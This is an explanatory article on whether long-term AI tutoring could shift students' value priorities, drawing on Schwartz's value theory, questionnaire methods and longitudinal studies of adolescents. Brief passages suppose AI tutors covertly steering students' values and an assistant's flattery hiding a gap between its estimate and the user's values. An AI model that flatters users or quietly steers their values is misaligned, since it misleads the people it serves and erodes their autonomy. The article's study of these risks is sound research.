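# Could Years of AI Tutoring Change What Students Value?

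## What value priorities are and how they are measured

An AI tutor is software that teaches through conversation using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write text. The term covers products made for schools and general chatbots such as ChatGPT when students use them to study, but not older teaching software that walks students through fixed exercises. Students increasingly learn by talking to AI tutors, and some countries have put them into most of their schools. Could years of this change which values students put first, for example achievement over helping others, or independence over tradition?

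A girl who talks to the same AI tutor four times a week, 36 school weeks a year, from age 11 to 18 will have about a thousand conversations with it. Most will be about schoolwork, such as fractions and essay plans, but some will be about decisions, such as which subjects to drop or whether to miss a friend's birthday the night before an exam. If the tutor changed what she cares about, though nobody designed it to, the result would be value drift, which is a gradual, lasting and unintended change in a learner's value priorities. She would also have grown up among parents, friends and teachers in those seven years, so a change in her values would not by itself show that the tutor caused it.

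### Values, priorities and attitudes

A value is a broad goal that a person holds important across situations, such as achievement, security or concern for others. Most current research on values uses the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003) gives obedience and honesty as examples of this breadth, since either can be relevant at work, in school, in sport, in politics or among friends.

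Value priorities are the relative importance a person gives to different values, as distinct from how highly they rate all of them. People tend to rate most values as at least mildly important, so we learn little from knowing that a student values kindness. *Values and value-related responses in early adolescence* (Zammit, Giordmaina and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 718 Year 7 and 615 Year 8 pupils in Malta, who strongly supported almost every principle about treating others well. Their answers varied more on some questions about conduct, such as admitting a mistake or challenging unfair treatment. Acting on one value usually means compromising on another, and the order of a person's values matters when they have to choose between them.

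Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes a laboratory game that shows why the order of values matters. Students in Israel divided money between themselves and an unnamed partner, and the cooperative choice meant giving up a little so that the partner got the most. Among students who rated benevolence (care for the people around them) high and power low, 87% cooperated. The figure was between 35% and 43% in each of the other combinations, including students who rated both values high, so benevolence predicted cooperation only among students who rated the competing value, power, low.

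An attitude is narrower than a value priority. It is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as a policy or a group, and it can change while priorities stay the same. Suppose the girl with the tutor puts the welfare of others first, and at 14 she supports a ban on phones in school because she thinks it stops bullying. The tutor then shows her some evidence that the ban leaves bullied pupils unable to call for help, and she turns against it. She changed her mind about the ban because she still puts the welfare of others first.

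This makes opinion questions a poor way to look for value drift. A widely used four-question survey sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and post-materialists, who put self-expression and quality of life first. One of its items is "fighting rising prices". Schwartz reports that when researchers replaced that item with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. The respondents' deeper goals presumably did not change with the wording. A tutoring study that asked students only about current issues would have the same problem, because their answers would reflect news and good arguments as well as values.

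### The circle of values

Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle by the motivation behind each. A later version divides the same circle into 19 values, though four groups are enough for most purposes. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, compare the arrangement to a colour circle. Each value blends into the next as hues do, so researchers may divide the circle as finely as their purpose requires.

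| Group | Values in it | What they aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | personal success; status and control over people and resources |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | the welfare of people close to one; tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | independent thought and action; novelty and challenge |
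| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | safety and stability; restraint and keeping to rules; respect for custom and religion |

Self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence, and openness to change lies opposite conservation. Hedonism, the tenth value, shares a border with both openness and self-enhancement. (Conservation here has nothing to do with wildlife; protecting nature belongs to universalism.)

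Values conflict when people can't act on both at the same time. An evening spent working for the top mark also serves a wish for status, so achievement and power are adjacent, but that evening can't also be spent helping a friend. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, describe an employee whose boss asks for something the employee objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, while refusing does the reverse. If both conformity and self-direction have recently become more important to this person, every such request will be painful, whichever way they answer. They argue that after enough of these episodes, one of the two values becomes less important.

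If that is right, a change in one value should come with changes in others. Bardi and colleagues tested this in four longitudinal studies, which question the same people more than once. The first followed 811 high-school students in and around Germany, aged 15 on average at the start. When one value became more important to a person, its neighbours on the circle rose slightly and the opposing values fell. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues produced the same pattern experimentally in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*. When they changed one set of values, compatible values rose and incompatible ones fell. In principle, then, steady encouragement of ambition could make kindness less important to the girl with the tutor, even if nobody argued against kindness.

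The circle holds up well across countries, though not perfectly. Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found the predicted order of all 19 values in the pooled data. When the groups were analysed separately, three of them (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) clearly departed from the pattern on one of the circle's two dimensions. The three self-enhancement values were also harder to tell apart in less developed countries. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that earlier tests in China gave inconsistent results. A finding about "self-enhancement" may therefore not mean quite the same thing in every school system that adopts an AI tutor.

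### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. Respondents read short descriptions of people and answer the question "How much like you is this person?" The questionnaire never mentions values. One portrait begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her." A student who answers that this person is very much like her scores high on self-direction. The current long version has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values, and shorter versions have 40 and 21.

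Respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 6: not like me at all, not like me, a little like me, moderately like me, like me, and very much like me. Four of the six options express some likeness because, as Schwartz and Cieciuch explain, people think of values as good things to have, so most answers fall in the upper part of the scale, where finer distinctions are needed. The developers simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item, so students starting secondary school can use it. Younger children need other questionnaires.

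Raw PVQ scores have a defect. Some people tick high numbers for nearly everything and others keep to the middle, whatever their priorities. Researchers usually correct for this by centring, which means subtracting a person's average rating across all items from each of that person's scores:

centred score = raw score − the person's average rating

GESIS, a German social-science institute, recommends using centred scores to compare the priorities of individuals or groups. The example below centres the scores of two invented students, Maya and Leo, with one score for each value group to keep the sums short.

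| | Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence | Openness | Conservation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, raw | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Leo, raw | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Maya and Leo, centred | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Leo a year later, raw | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Leo a year later, centred | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Maya's raw score for every value is two points higher than Leo's, but their priorities are identical. Both rank self-transcendence (concern for others) first, self-enhancement and openness equal second, and conservation last. A year later, Leo rates self-enhancement two points higher and everything else the same as before. His centred score for self-transcendence drops from +1 to +0.5. By his own account he cares about other people as much as he did, but self-transcendence now ranks second, behind self-enhancement.

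The drop occurs because centred scores add up to about zero, so when one rises, others must fall. Students could therefore be described in a headline as "caring less about others" when they only care more about success, and telling the difference would require the raw scores. But centring alone cannot produce the circle of values. It lowered each of Leo's other three groups by the same half-point, whereas Bardi and colleagues found that neighbouring values rose a little and opposing ones fell.

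Centring removes a person's average rating, but Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that this average can carry real information. The labels on the scale have plain meanings, so someone who marks every portrait as unlike them may be less guided by values than other people are. If seven years of tutoring left Maya a little more indifferent to everything, and all her ratings fell by one, her centred scores would not change. Centring is the right method for measuring priorities, but a careful study would also report the raw averages.

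When students in Israel answered the PVQ twice, two weeks apart, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across the ten values. In Germany, over six weeks, they ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. Some of the apparent change over a short period is therefore noise. The four groups are measured more reliably than the narrow values because they draw on more items. Schwartz and Cieciuch checked how consistently people answered the items for each value and group. All four groups passed the usual threshold in all 49 samples, but achievement, measured on its own, passed a lower threshold in only 27. This is a problem because achievement is the value people most readily suspect a tutor of promoting.

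### What a shift in values can mean

Researchers use the word "shift" for quite different changes in values. The briefest is value activation, a temporary rise in a value's weight after something brings it to mind. In Schwartz's examples, a job offer can activate achievement and a car accident can activate security. Even seeing words related to a value in a puzzle may activate it. An hour of exam practice with a tutor could plausibly have the same effect.

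Temporary activation of a value is hard to separate from lasting change because both show up on the same questionnaire. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) reviewed 25 experiments and pointed out that people who answer just after a cue that activates a value will probably rate that value higher than they otherwise would. In their account, lasting change also requires the person to build a new way of seeing things and connect it to existing beliefs. They think this is more likely when the prompting is gradual and repeated, which fairly describes daily tutoring, but they call the mechanisms unclear.

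Researchers look at lasting change in a group's values in two ways. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average rating of a value over time. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their positions relative to one another on a value, expressed as a correlation between old and new scores. The ranking is of people on one value, not of the values one person holds. If every student in a year group moves up half a point on self-enhancement, the average rises by half a point, but the correlation is 1 because the students' relative positions are the same. If half the students go up by half a point and the other half go down by the same amount, the average stays the same but the order changes.

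Bardi and colleagues note that psychologists' belief that values are stable rests mainly on correlations of this kind. But a correlation can stay high even when everyone's values shift together. A tutor that nudged all its students equally in one direction would change the mean but not the rank order. A tutor that amplified each student's existing leanings might change neither, because students who cared about a value would care more and those who were indifferent would care less. The change would then appear only in the spread of scores.

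### Effect size

Studies of values use different questionnaires and scales, so comparing their results requires a common unit. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that the average member of the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group. At a *d* of 0.5, that figure rises to about 69%, though the two groups' scores still mostly overlap.

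Effect size differs from statistical significance, which concerns whether chance could easily explain a difference. With enough people, even tiny differences become significant. In national samples of about 5,900 Italians and 3,200 South Africans, Schwartz found that men and women differed significantly on all ten values in both countries. Only three of those twenty differences had an effect size above 0.25.

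In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had American adults either discuss someone else's dilemma with a chatbot or read a fixed AI-written text about it. They measured how far each person put self-enhancement and openness ahead of the other two groups of values. Compared with the readers, those who had talked to a chatbot moved towards self-enhancement and openness by 0.31 to 0.43 points, depending on the chatbot. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.84 gives a *d* between 0.37 and 0.51. That is a sizeable effect for a conversation of ten minutes or less, but *d* does not measure how long an effect lasts, and this one had shrunk to almost nothing by the next task.

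## How a tutor could influence what a student values

Most theory about how people pass on values comes from research on parents. An AI tutor differs from a parent and usually isn't teaching a lesson about values. But the theory divides influence into steps, and each step could in principle happen while a student gets help with an essay.

### Perceiving a value, then accepting it

*Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* (Grusec and Goodnow, 1994) proposed that a child adopts a parent's value in two steps, first perceiving the parent's message accurately and then accepting it. If a father scolds his son for shutting his sister out of a game and means "be kind", but the boy hears "be quiet", the boy hasn't adopted his father's value, even if he was willing to. Acceptance is more likely when the child thinks the parent's reaction is appropriate, wants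 to share the parent's position, and feels that the value is his or her own idea. *Beyond Cognition* (1994), a commentary on the proposal, judged that it best fits middle childhood and adolescence, which are also the school years when a child is most likely to have a tutor.

A tutor rarely tells a student off. If it writes that her essay needs a clearer answer to the question, she correctly takes this as advice about essays, so on this account there is no value for her to accept or reject. When a tutor does convey a value, it is more likely to meet some of the three conditions for accepting it than others. Its comments will mostly seem appropriate, because she asked for them, but she has less reason to want to agree with it than with her mother. A tutor that asks questions and lets her work out the answer may meet the last condition, since a conclusion it steered her towards can feel like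 her own.

*How Values Are Learned* (Grusec, 2019) describes five settings in which children learn values, including discipline. The closest to tutoring is guided learning, in which an adult teaches at the child's level and the child adopts the adult's way of thinking, including the adult's values. Grusec's example is a father who likes to choose bedtime stories about kindness. He conveys his values through the stories he chooses, without correcting the child. A tutor also makes choices whenever it suggests an example or a counterargument.

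### The automatic and effortful routes

In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin (2011) model how values change in people of any age. They treat a value as a central schema, a mental structure through which a person interprets events. On the model's automatic route, something in the surroundings brings a different value to mind without the person noticing. In one study they cite, Chinese people fluent in English who answered a values questionnaire in English gave more priority to individualistic values than those who answered it in Chinese.

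The effortful route begins when something makes a person reconsider a value. This can work because people seldom have reasons ready for values that everyone around them shares. Russo and colleagues describe experiments by Maio and Olson in which listing reasons for and against self-transcendence values changed how highly people rated them. In other experiments, people who had practised arguing about equality were better able to defend it against a later attack. A tutor that made students debate their values might therefore make those values easier to change at first but harder to change with practice.

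Bardi and Goodwin expect the first change to be temporary on either route, because the old schema still guides most of what the person does. For a change to last, the cues or challenges usually have to recur in the same direction, as when an immigrant hears the new language every day. Occasionally one long discussion is enough, if it connects the value to many parts of a person's life.

The two theories disagree about a tutor that never mentions values. In Grusec and Goodnow's theory, a message has no effect if nobody perceives it. In Bardi and Goodwin's model, going unnoticed helps a message change people's values because they don't resist it.

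### Feedback on a history essay

Bardi and Goodwin list five "facilitators" that can set off value change: priming, adaptation, identification, consistency maintenance and direct persuasion. All five could occur in one homework assignment. Suppose the girl with the tutor is now 14 and has to write about whether the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were right. Her draft is mostly about families who couldn't afford bread. The tutor replies that the draft is vivid but one-sided, suggests a paragraph on how machines made cloth cheaper, and adds that this would take the essay into the top grade band.

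The tutor primes values through the considerations it chooses to raise. It could have brought up the customs of a skilled trade (tradition) or the danger of riots (security), but it brought up productivity and, in passing, her grade. Doing this once is harmless, but if the tutor makes the "other side" the economic one in essay after essay, it repeats the cue as the automatic route requires.

Adaptation works through rewards. Bardi and Goodwin argue that people come to endorse the values their surroundings encourage and care less about those they can't act on. (Security is an exception, since people who lack it want it more.) They cite a study by Kohn and Schooler in which employees whose jobs required self-direction were more self-directed ten years later, though independent people may also look for such jobs. By the same logic, a student whose tutor praises bold arguments should make more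 of them, and may come to care more about boldness. But praise can also change what students do without changing what they value. In *The emotional costs of parents' conditional regard*, college students who thought their parents' regard had depended on how they behaved or performed tended to do what their parents wanted, but they did it out of inner pressure and resented it. A tutor's approval matters far less than a parent's, so it would probably create less pressure and change behaviour less.

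A tutor also shows which reasons count as good. If it treats output figures as evidence and the weavers' loyalty to one another as sentiment, she may learn to sort reasons the same way. Bardi and Goodwin describe a similar process, identification, in which people who join a group start to interpret events as its members do. They note that new employees who spent time with mentors changed their values. It is unclear whether anyone identifies with software in this way, but identification may not require contact with real people. In a classroom experiment reported by Russo and colleagues, participants watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives up ordinary life for the wilderness. Afterward they rated stimulation, self-direction and universalism higher and conservation lower, though the experiment did not test whether the change lasted.

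Then she rewrites the essay, which could influence her values through consistency maintenance. People who argue for a position in their own words tend to move towards it, because they don't like to see themselves as saying things they don't believe. Actions can have the same effect. Grusec cites a study that followed 10- to 12-year-olds for six months and found that their behaviour predicted later changes in their values somewhat better than their values predicted changes in behaviour. Russo and colleagues also describe a half-hour exercise, designed by Arieli and colleagues, in which participants finished by writing an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. Participants' self-transcendence values were still higher four weeks later, with an effect size of 0.43. But the exercise included several other tasks, so the essay may not have caused the change. Participants also wrote about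 benevolence itself, while our student is writing about looms and can always tell herself that she did it for the grade. If she pastes in a paragraph the tutor wrote, she hasn't argued for anything, so a tutor that does more of her work may influence her less in this way.

Finally, the tutor could try to persuade her directly that progress matters more than livelihoods. Bardi and Goodwin think little value change happens this way, because open attempts to change people's values provoke resistance. They expect persuasion to work best on values a person holds weakly or already rates highly, and in cultures where people see schools as a legitimate source of values. A tutor that an education ministry has put into classrooms might have some of that legitimacy.

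### The hidden curriculum

The hidden curriculum is what a school teaches through its routines and rewards rather than its lessons. A school that ranks pupils every term teaches them something about competition, whatever its teachers say about it. An AI tutor has routines too. It answers immediately at any hour, works with one student at a time, and helps mostly with graded work. Those routines could encourage students to value speed, convenience and individual achievement, even if everything the tutor wrote were neutral.

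In *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) argue that general chatbots put speed, fluency and convenience ahead of effort. Students already tend to mistake mental effort for a sign that they are learning badly, and such tools may reinforce this. Favero and colleagues also warn that ready-made answers steer students towards conventional reasoning. That could make students' essays more alike, but students would not necessarily come to value conformity in Schwartz's sense.

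Economic incentives may have the same effect. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) notes that AI raises teaching productivity most clearly where learning goals are structured, rule-based and easy to assess. Schools that judge teaching by test results therefore have a reason to expand AI teaching in those areas. Students would then spend more time on work that can be scored and less on work that can't, such as discussing a novel in class.

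A tutor could also influence values indirectly, by replacing time spent with other people. In Grusec's account, one way people learn values is by taking part in activities with others. A student who used to ring a friend about homework, and sometimes explained things in return, regularly practised helping. If she now asks the tutor instead, she loses that practice, even if the tutor never gives her any message about helpfulness. This loss wouldn't apply to a student who always worked alone.

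These arguments are plausible, but none is backed by measurements of students' values, and some of the hidden curriculum may not be specific to AI. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students compared a tutor they saw as human with one they saw as AI, and described the feedback from both as "efficient" or "concise". The tutor's design also matters. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) describes a tutor scripted to encourage effort and avoid solving tasks outright. Its 13 student and teacher evaluators liked it partly for those limits. If such a tutor has a hidden curriculum, it teaches perseverance more than convenience.

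### Reasons to expect little effect

Students decide what to use a tutor for. *Socialization in Adolescence* (2014) reports that most researchers now see influence running both ways in socialization, the process by which young people take on the values of their society. Psychologists once saw it as something adults do to children. An ambitious student asks a tutor how to get the top mark, a student who worries about a friend asks how to help, and each gets answers that fit the values they already had. Heavy users of a tutor might therefore hold different values from light users even if the tutor hasn't changed anyone's values.

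Students mostly ask AI for help with schoolwork. Favero and colleagues cite a survey of 1,200 students aged 18 to 24, whose most common uses of AI included starting papers and projects (49%), summarising texts (48%) and brainstorming (45%). A tutor has some room to favour one value over another when helping with the Luddite essay, but almost none when helping with a page of quadratic equations, except through the hidden curriculum.

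Values are also hard to change one at a time. Bardi and Goodwin note that people remember events that fit their central schemas, and forget or reinterpret events that don't. Because values form a system, a tutor that made achievement more important would be pushing against benevolence, which the girl's family and friends may reinforce daily. The whole system can shift, but homework feedback isn't a life-changing event, and in the studies by Bardi and colleagues, larger changes accompanied life-changing events.

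Finally, a tutor has nothing comparable to a parent's standing with a child. Grusec treats parents as special because they have more control over children than anyone else, and longer and more sustained access to them. If the girl's thousand conversations with the tutor last 20 minutes each, they come to about 330 hours in seven years, or less than an hour a week. Parents also comfort their children and do them favours, which builds the relationship that makes teaching effective. *Parenting Styles, Internalization of Values and Self-Esteem* found that adolescents from warm families in Spain, Portugal and Brazil gave higher priority to self-transcendence and conservation. This is a correlation, and shared genes or the children's own behaviour could explain part of it.

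The strength of this last objection depends on how students see the tutor. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) asks whether AI tutors are still tools or are becoming social agents that learners wrongly credit with understanding, care or authority. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, seven students called the human tutor's feedback personalised and seven said the same of the AI's, although three rated the human's feedback better because it seemed more personal. Parents' influence also varies from value to value. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* cites a study of 98 East German students and their parents in which self-transcendence carried over between generations more strongly than self-enhancement. That may leave more room for outside influence on ambition than on kindness.

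### An assistant that holds values in place

A personalised tutor might also keep a student's values from changing. Suppose the girl tells it at 12 that she wants to be a doctor like her mother, and it remembers. At 15 she has begun to care more about independence and less about following her family, but the tutor still presents every chemistry topic as a step towards medical school because it is trying to respect the values she expressed at 12.

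Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of this problem in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each simulated user's values are represented as a position in space, and each user has an assistant that estimates this position. The values that would suit the user best have their own position, which moves as circumstances change. At every step, the assistant's estimate moves towards the user's current values, while the user's values are pulled towards both the assistant's estimate and the values that would suit them best. The full model adds the influence of friends and some random exploration.

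For one user and one assistant, with circumstances changing at a steady speed, the user ends up trailing behind by a fixed distance:

lag = speed of change × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant learns, and w is how strongly the student responds to circumstances. The default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. Suppose circumstances move one unit per step and the student keeps pace. The assistant closes a tenth of its gap to her at each step, so it keeps pace only when it is 10 units behind. It pulls her back by a tenth of that gap, or one unit per step, so she needs a forward pull of two units to advance by one. The forward pull is 5% of her distance from the values that would suit her, so she must be 40 units behind them. Without the assistant, she would need a forward pull of only one unit and would lag by 20, so the assistant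 doubles her lag. An assistant that learned five times as fast would reduce the lag to 24 units.

She might not notice. The model assumes that people use an assistant less when its estimate differs from their values, but in this example that gap stays at 10 units however strongly the assistant pulls. Tomašev and colleagues call it a "trust trap" when user and assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding any gap between them.

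In the equations, the student and the assistant catch up if circumstances stop changing, so anchoring then only delays change. If the assistant's estimate partly reflects fixed values that its developer chose, the assistant also pulls all its users towards the same point, even if they never meet. This is a form of value drift. The same software could hold students to their past in some respects and draw them together in others.

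The model shows what would follow if assistants pull people towards their past values. It contains no data on whether they do, and its settings are assumptions. It also assumes that people's values should follow their changing circumstances, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge is sometimes wrong. If a girl's classmates turn cruel, a tutor that kept her close to her earlier kindness would be helping her.

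In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) suggest that over repeated conversations with an agreeable chatbot, a user may also keep exploring some options while losing sight of others, and may grow more confident without learning anything new. If this happened with values, it would strengthen each student's existing leanings.

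### What each account predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations about students who use a tutor for years, compared with otherwise similar students who don't.

| Account | Average values | Differences between students | After they stop using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pull | shift in the tutor's direction | stay the same or shrink | most of the shift remains |
| Little effect | no different | no different | nothing to reverse |
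| Anchoring | change less than other students' | old rank order lasts longer | students catch up |
| Amplification | may not move | grow | unclear |

If a tutor pulls its students towards the same values, the effect should be stronger in those who use it more, and tutors that favour different values should move students in different directions. A change in one value should also shift others in the pattern of Schwartz's circle, with neighbouring values moving the same way and opposing values moving the other way. If the hidden curriculum explains the change, the tutor's routine should matter more than the wording of its feedback. A tutor that hands over answers should then affect students differently from one that makes them work for answers, even when both teach the same history. If self-persuasion explains the change, students who write their own arguments should change more than those who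 copy the tutor's.

The little-effect account could still be right if tutoring briefly activates a value, as long as the difference in students' answers is gone when they answer again weeks later. It could also be right if heavy users are more ambitious than light users, as long as they already were before they started using the tutor.

Anchoring requires a tutor that remembers personal information, so a tutor that starts afresh each session should not cause it. The effect should be easiest to see when students' lives are changing quickly, such as after they move to a new school. Anchoring could also cancel out a tutor's influence on students as a group. For example, if most students become more ambitious as they grow up, a tutor that promotes ambition but also keeps each student close to their earlier values could leave average ambition the same as it would have been without a tutor.

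## How much values change between childhood and adulthood

The girl with the AI tutor would change between 11 and 18 even if she never used it. Longitudinal studies measure how much values change in ordinary life. Most of those described here finished before ChatGPT appeared, so they show roughly how students' values change without AI tutors.

### Average change in adolescence

Daniel and Benish-Weisman (2018), in *Value Development during Adolescence*, followed 520 students at four schools in northern Israel from about age 13 to 16. Slightly under half were Jewish and the rest were Arab. The students answered the 40-item PVQ four times, a year apart, and the researchers centred the scores. On average, power became more important and tradition less important. Self-direction rose among the Jewish students but not among the Arab students. The other seven values, including achievement and benevolence,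 showed no clear average change.

Individual students varied a good deal around these averages. At least 80% became more interested in power, if only slightly. The paper gives two figures for the share of students who came to value achievement more, 85% in its text and 59% in its table. The lower figure is more plausible, since the average for achievement barely moved.

Studies of younger and older adolescents agree about power but about little else. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 382 pupils six times over two years, starting at age 10. Self-enhancement, which includes power, and openness to change both rose. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) followed 465 students, three-quarters of them boys, from 15 to 18. Concern for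 nature and the wish to dominate others rose, while benevolence, stimulation and hedonism fell. Stimulation is part of openness to change, so openness may grow in early adolescence and partly decline later, but the samples also differ in ways other than age.

These trends resemble the changes people might fear from an AI tutor. If a school gave every student a tutor at 11 and surveyed their values then and again at 16, it would probably find that they valued power more and tradition less, even if the tutor had no effect.

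The Israeli students' values shifted in the pattern of the circle of values even though they had no tutor, so finding the same pattern in tutored students would not show that a tutor was responsible either.

### A yardstick for yearly change

The table shows the Israeli results as effect sizes for all ten values. For example, the average score for power rose from 2.70 to 2.97 over three years. Dividing that 0.27-point rise by the starting standard deviation of 1.18 gives a *d* of 0.23, or about 0.08 a year.

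| Value | Change in points, age 13 to 16 | *d* over three years | *d* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.08 |
| Self-direction | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| Security | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Tradition | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Benevolence | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Conformity | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Universalism | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Hedonism | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
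| Achievement | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Stimulation | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Ignoring direction, the average value moved by about 0.03 a year. Daniel and Benish-Weisman also fitted trend lines that include students who missed a survey, which gave somewhat faster rates for the values that changed most. Tradition fell by about 0.10 a year, and self-direction rose by about 0.12 a year among Jewish students. A reasonable yardstick is therefore 0.03 a year for a typical value and 0.1 for a fast-changing one.

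These figures are rough because they come from four schools in one country. They may also understate the rise in power, since students who missed the last survey had rated it higher two years earlier. But they are good enough to show whether an effect is large or small. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, for example, a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot moved people's values as far as a fast-changing value moves in four or five years of adolescence. It seems unlikely that such a short conversation could cause that much lasting change, so it is not surprising that the effect faded quickly.

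A tutor's lasting effect could be much smaller and still matter. An effect of 0.03 a year would double the typical rate of change and add up to about 0.2 over seven years.

This yardstick applies to groups, but individual students change faster than the group average because some students' increases offset others' decreases. In the Israeli study, students' yearly trends for achievement and benevolence had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 in the same units. If the girl with the tutor scored 0.2 higher on achievement after a year, that would be ordinary, and her parents could conclude nothing about the tutor from it.

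### How well students keep their places

The average scores moved slowly, but many students changed rank relative to one another. Among the Jewish students in Israel, the correlation between one year's scores and the next averaged 0.46 at the start of the study and 0.59 at the end. Among the Arab students, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.34. Over the full three years, the correlation was 0.38 for the Jewish students and 0.25 for the Arab students. Daniel and Benish-Weisman suggest that rank-order stability was lower among the Arab students because, as members of a minority, they have to reconcile more conflicting expectations, but the study did not test this explanation.

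Some of this movement is measurement noise, but noise doesn't explain why stability increases with age. In *Middle childhood development in personal values*, Daniel, Misgav and Chomsky (2024) found that stability was already rising among 298 children surveyed annually four times from about age 7. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people who were in their twenties at the start. Their correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, both much higher than the three-year figures for the Israeli teenagers.

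How people compare with others on each value can change without much change in the order of their own values. Among the pupils whom Vecchione and colleagues followed from age 10, three-quarters had personal rankings that correlated at 0.85 or more with their rankings two years earlier. Only about 5% had correlations of 0.12 or less. Part of this stability comes from priorities that nearly everyone shares, such as putting benevolence above power. In the study of 15- to 18-year-olds, the correlation between students' old and new profiles averaged 0.66, but it fell to 0.45 for the part of each profile that set a student apart from the others.

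### Which children change most

*Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 panels from six countries, with 7,126 children and adolescents. The panels' average starting ages ranged from about 6 to 15. Participants reported their values two to six times, at intervals of three months to two years. The youngest answered with the help of pictures or animations, and the adolescents completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ).

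The researchers wanted to know whether children's values change more when they are incoherent. A child who puts both conformity and self-direction at the top has incoherent values, because the two conflict. So does a child who rates achievement high but power, its neighbour on the circle, low. For each child, they calculated how badly the first ratings fitted the circle and how much the child's values changed afterwards.

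Children with less coherent values did change more. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.40 when coherence was measured against the typical pattern in the child's own sample, and between 0.15 and 0.20 when it was measured against Schwartz's theoretical circle. Age made little difference to this link, although older children's values were more coherent to begin with. One explanation is that people change to relieve conflict between their values, as Bardi and colleagues argued. Another is that some children answer carelessly. Their answers would look incoherent in the first survey and different in the second, even if their values had stayed the same. Daniel and colleagues say that their results don't identify the mechanism.

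If the first explanation is right, students with unsettled values might be the easiest for a tutor to influence, but they would also change the most without one. A study comparing heavy and light users of a tutor would need to check that the two groups started with equally coherent values.

### Change in adulthood

Long-running panel studies suggest that values keep changing after early adulthood, but more slowly than before and partly in the opposite direction. Researchers once assumed that values settled by that age.

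Two studies use the same Dutch online survey panel. In one of them, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) analysed 1,599 people aged 16 to 84 who had answered all seven values surveys between 2008 and 2020. The youngest group, born between 1980 and 1992, changed most. Benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security became more important to them, while stimulation and power became less important. Their rank-order correlations over the 12 years averaged 0.34, compared with 0.47 among people born between 1946 and 1964. But the youngest group had only 106 members, so its figures are imprecise.

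Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used a larger sample of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 and covered 11 years, ending in 2019. They reported yearly change in standard deviations, so their results can be compared directly with the yardstick. Universalism rose by 0.021 a year and hedonism by 0.008, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Conformity, benevolence and self-direction showed no clear average change. The fastest of these rates, for universalism, is about a fifth of the rate for a fast-changing value in adolescence.

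The two studies mostly agree, but they used the same panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate ones. They also label some answers differently. Leijen and colleagues found no change in achievement but a fall in power among younger people, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu found a fall in achievement. The first study counted the item "social recognition" as power, and the second counted it as part of achievement. Other differences are harder to explain, such as the rise in self-direction among younger people that only the first study found.

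The longest records come from Germany. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) compared two panels of people born in the 1960s and 1970s. The first followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28. The second covered 7,833 people from the general population over 26 years, though most took part for only some of that time. The second panel's average age was 21 in 1990 and about 45 in 2016.

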